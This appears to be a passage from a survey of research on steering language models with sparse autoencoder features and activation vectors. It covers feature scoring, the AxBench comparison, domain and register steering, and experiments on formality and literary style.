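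For the input score, they take up to 100 passages in which the feature is strongly active and find the token in each passage where it peaks. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the 20. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by ten times the strength of the most active feature. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the score is

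$$S_{\text{out}}=\Big[\Big(1-\frac{r}{V}\Big)p\Big]_{\text{steered}}-\Big[\Big(1-\frac{r}{V}\Big)p\Big]_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, active on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that favours "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

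In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers typically have high input scores, and those in the last third have high output scores. Few features score high on both. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of favoured tokens in a short continuation from 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping the same number of random features did not raise it significantly. Some of the improvement comes from how success was measured, because the measure and the output score both depend on the same 20 tokens.

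A feature that is active on contracts may detect them without helping the model write contract prose. For example, the model might use it to interpret "party" as a signatory, which wouldn't help it write a lease. But a low output score wouldn't prove this. Suppose steering gives 100 legal words a total probability of 0.30, spread evenly. The most likely word then has a probability of 0.003, and the output score is about the same, whereas a feature that gives "hair" alone a probability of 0.30 scores about 0.30. A threshold of 0.01, which removed about 60% of the features in the study, would also remove the legal feature. Middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found most of their context neurons, typically had low scores of both kinds.

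A similar distinction applies to steering vectors made from example texts. Researchers often average the activations over texts that already have the desired style. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared this with taking the activation at the end of a prompt that asks for the style, just before the model answers. Their targets included emoji-heavy answers, rhetorical questions, mentions of a given thing, and refusals. A language model judge counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and was readable. Averaged over three chat models, the success rate was 20% with activations from finished texts and 48% with activations from the end of the prompt. For a contract, the most useful activation may likewise be the one just before the first clause.

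### AxBench and the attempts to improve on it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential comparison of steering methods. Its main test covers four layers in two Gemma 2 chat models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the automatic labels of dictionary features. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero, so an answer full of legal terms that ignores the question scores 0.

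The same study measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in existing text:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
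| Dictionary feature, chosen by detection accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Dictionary features did much worse than prompts, and also worse than the simple difference between averages. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing dictionary features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. So even an excellent probe for contracts could be a very poor way to make a model write a contract.

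Wu and colleagues attribute some of the dictionary's poor result to its labels, which often describe single tokens and miss broader properties. Arad and colleagues later tried to choose better features by dropping those with output scores below 0.1. On AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, this raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These results are close to LoRA's (0.602 and 0.580) but about half of what prompts achieved. The two- to threefold improvement the team describes is relative to AxBench's original figures. Compared with its own unfiltered run, the gain was 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the scores for prompts and LoRA cover all of them.

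Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the labels with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag with features that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, though less well than prompts. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so features chosen only by when they are active can steer well if the match is good.

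The tags are topics, such as baseball, so this doesn't show that the method works for genre. But the share of active tokens defines a context feature, and the same procedure could use CORE's register labels instead of the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for producing text.

### Legal words without legal prose

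Joshi and colleagues ran the closest test to the contract example, steering four small models towards medical, financial and legal text. For each feature, they subtracted its average strength on Wikipedia passages from its average strength on passages from the target domain. They set negative differences to zero, divided by the largest difference, and raised each feature in proportion to the result. This changes many features at once, which suits a kind of text that no single feature covers.

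The prompts were 20 fragments of everyday conversation. In GPT-2, steering toward law raised the similarity between the continuations and real legal text from 0.14 to 0.55. A separate classifier assigned 42% of the steered continuations to law, compared with 11% without steering. With steering toward medicine and finance, the figures were 97% and 100%.

The steered text had legal vocabulary but was hardly legal prose. One sample strings together "appeal grounds", "Court proceedings" and "Court of Appeal". The legal output was very repetitive, with only 19% of its word pairs distinct. Steering also substantially increased perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. A list of legal terms can get a high similarity score because the score doesn't measure whether the text has sentences, clauses or a sensible order. The features may also concern law as a topic, since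 legal passages differ from Wikipedia in topic, register and genre.

Some of the damage may be due to the weakness of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. With medical steering, 58% of word pairs in Gemma 3 1B's output were distinct, compared with 72% when the steering was too weak to have an effect.

### Styles of explanation and kinds of question

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas adjust the features separately for each text instead of adding a fixed vector. They introduced the method in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) and tested it more widely in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026). The task is to give feedback on short C++ programs at one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

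Their SAEs read a model's attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens each position draws on. The method has four steps:

1. Average the feature strengths over example feedback at each level *k* to get a prototype **c**ₖ.
2. Let the model write its own feedback, and record the feature strengths **z**.
3. Compute the squared distance *d*ₖ from **z** to each prototype, and convert the distances into probabilities *P*ₖ = exp(−*d*ₖ)/Σⱼ exp(−*d*ⱼ).
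4. Change **z** in small steps that raise the probability of the target level *T*, then rebuild the queries from it and generate again.

Working out the gradient shows the direction of each step:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{z}}\log P_T=2\Big(\mathbf{c}_T-\sum_j P_j\,\mathbf{c}_j\Big).$$

The push points from a weighted average of all the prototypes towards the target prototype, **c**_T. As *P*_T approaches 1, the average approaches **c**_T and the push weakens, so the features can stop well short of the prototype. This helps preserve variety, since moving the features straight to the prototype made the outputs more alike.

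The 2026 experiments on Phi-3 Mini had modest results. GPT-4o assigned 25% of the feedback steered with SAE features to the intended level, compared with 22% for a fixed vector made from example pairs and 21% for the same optimisation without an SAE. Guessing among the six levels would give 17%. Success with SAE features ranged from 8% for "apply" and 11% for "remember" to 55% for "evaluate", which the model favoured anyway. Claude, as a second judge, gave similar averages of 27%, 25% and 21% for the three methods. In the 2025 version, steering without an SAE often mixed several levels in one response, and using sparse features reduced this mixing.

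The judges also decided whether the feedback engaged with the student's code, and the sparse method did best on this for nearly every level. This is a fairly weak test of whether steering preserved the content, since feedback can discuss the right program and still misidentify the bug. The levels also differ in content as well as style, because feedback that evaluates a program has to make different points from feedback that recalls a definition.

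Morise (2026) obtained better results with a simpler task in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. Llama 3.1 8B had to generate one question about a topic, and steering alone determined which of seven kinds it should be, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. Morise measured how often each dictionary feature was active in example questions of each kind, then calculated a vector to move these frequencies towards those of the target kind. The calculation excluded features that would take the text too far from the example questions as a whole.

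At the best steering strengths, over 90% of the questions were of the intended kind for four of the seven kinds, and about 60 to 70% were for the other three. Steering beat a written instruction on most kinds in Llama and on five of seven in Gemma 2 9B. Steering can therefore work better than prompting, at least for narrow distinctions that the model may not follow from a short instruction. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the figures are the best across many strengths. The judge also scored only each question's kind, fluency and form, so a steered question could drift off topic without losing points.

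### Register labels on a steering grid

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone, at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this test covers only one cell of a grid. Their grid varies the strength and compares steering with a single feature, with several features together, and with random directions that distort the activation by the same amount.

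The researchers began with three small chat models that each used a narrow vocabulary when answering open questions like "What's a question that fascinates you?" Qwen3 1.7B repeatedly used words like "consciousness" and "existence", while Gemma 2 2B wrote about being an AI. The researchers looked for features that were more active on these answers than on recipes and car repair instructions. Three of the Qwen features had labels for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers ("I don't have personal thoughts") and wonder at the cosmos.

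If the disclaimer label described what the feature causes, raising the feature should produce more disclaimers. The next table shows the results when the team asked Qwen about its own nature, with another feature for comparison.

| Strength | Disclaimer feature: answers with a disclaimer | "Humans creating art" feature: answers with philosophical words |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3% | 0% |
| −500 | 73% | 10% |
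| 0 | 88% | 50% |
| +500 | 34% | 99% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 92% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the researchers raised or lowered the feature. At +500, the model no longer denied having thoughts and spoke like a philosopher "deep in contemplation and introspection". The label described when the feature is active in ordinary answers, which differed from what raising it caused. The art feature behaved much more as expected, with a nearly steady rise.

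But the philosopher's text was often badly damaged. At +500, a standard check for repeated words and very short answers found no problems, but the variety of vocabulary had fallen to 46% of its normal level, and 84 of 96 answers contained recycled phrases. For another Qwen feature, an apparent reversal at high strength was just a breakdown into loops and incoherent strings of words. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other clear case of one coherent style replacing another.

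Gemma provides a cleaner example because its text stayed nearly as varied as normal. Steering its disclaimer feature at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, and every answer used a collective "we", up from 6%. The feature's label predicts fewer disclaimers, so only the "we" is unexpected. Qwen's result contradicts its label most directly, but most of that text was damaged. Together, these cases are good evidence that a label can be incomplete, but weaker evidence that labels are often wrong.

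The team then steered with all three Qwen features together. Their directions are nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so their sum has a length of √(3 + 2 × 0.33), or about 1.91. Pushing against each at 500 is therefore about as large a change as pushing against one at 955. Some recipes and repair instructions kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients or details. The next table compares pushes of similar size.

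| What the team pushed against | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| Philosophy feature alone, at 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| All three register features, at 500 each | 7 of 72 |
| Fifty random directions, at 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features, at 500 each | 0 of 360 |

So the size of the push doesn't explain this failure. The other sets of features also damaged the text, but in different ways. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for filling a text with sensible content. Seven answers, four of them recipes, are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the difference between one feature and three is much less certain than the difference between the three and random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing against one feature did almost as much damage as pushing equally hard against three, while random directions did very little.

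Llama also had the best result for steering register. Raising its top register feature made the register's characteristic words appear in 50 to 80% of recipes and repair instructions, depending on the prompt, and 83% of these texts had no recycled phrases. But the team measured register by counting nouns such as "brain", "consciousness" and "intelligence", so the feature may have changed the subject more than the register.

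### Formality, layout and literary technique

Formality is easier to separate from subject matter, but a model's usual style limits what an experiment can show. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Without steering, two of its models write formally about 55 to 58% of the time, and two others about 73 to 78%. The study therefore looks for formality features in the first pair and informality features in the second, which has more room to become informal than more formal. Even a coherent change in the output may not match the feature's label. For example, the informal-speech feature described earlier made a model add needless background.

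The clearest experiments on layout use steering vectors made from instructions. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computes these vectors by comparing a model's activations on a request with and without an added instruction, such as to answer in lowercase or in JSON, and taking the difference. In Phi-3, the vectors for lowercase, JSON and avoiding commas form separate groups. The study tests each format with and without the written instruction, and with and without steering, which can show whether steering adds anything to a prompt. A program can check formats like these, so the results needn't depend on a judge's taste. But the vectors represent a request for a format, which may differ from the features that are active on text already in that format. Comparable tests of dictionary features for headings, bullet lists or citations seem to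 be lacking.

A few demonstrations of steering literary style are more direct. In an example from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents dictionaries for Qwen models, the model continues a story in modern Chinese. Activating a feature for classical Chinese moved the continuation towards a classical style while keeping the story's general direction. This is what steering a register should do, but it is a single showcase example.

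*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports single features that control literary techniques in two models with different designs, such as defamiliarisation, which describes ordinary things as if they were strange. The study found no single feature for free indirect discourse, in which a narrator slips into a character's thoughts without quotation marks, and suggests that some techniques depend more on structure than on vocabulary. Producing a contract may also take more than one feature, because a contract relies on terms it defined many clauses earlier.
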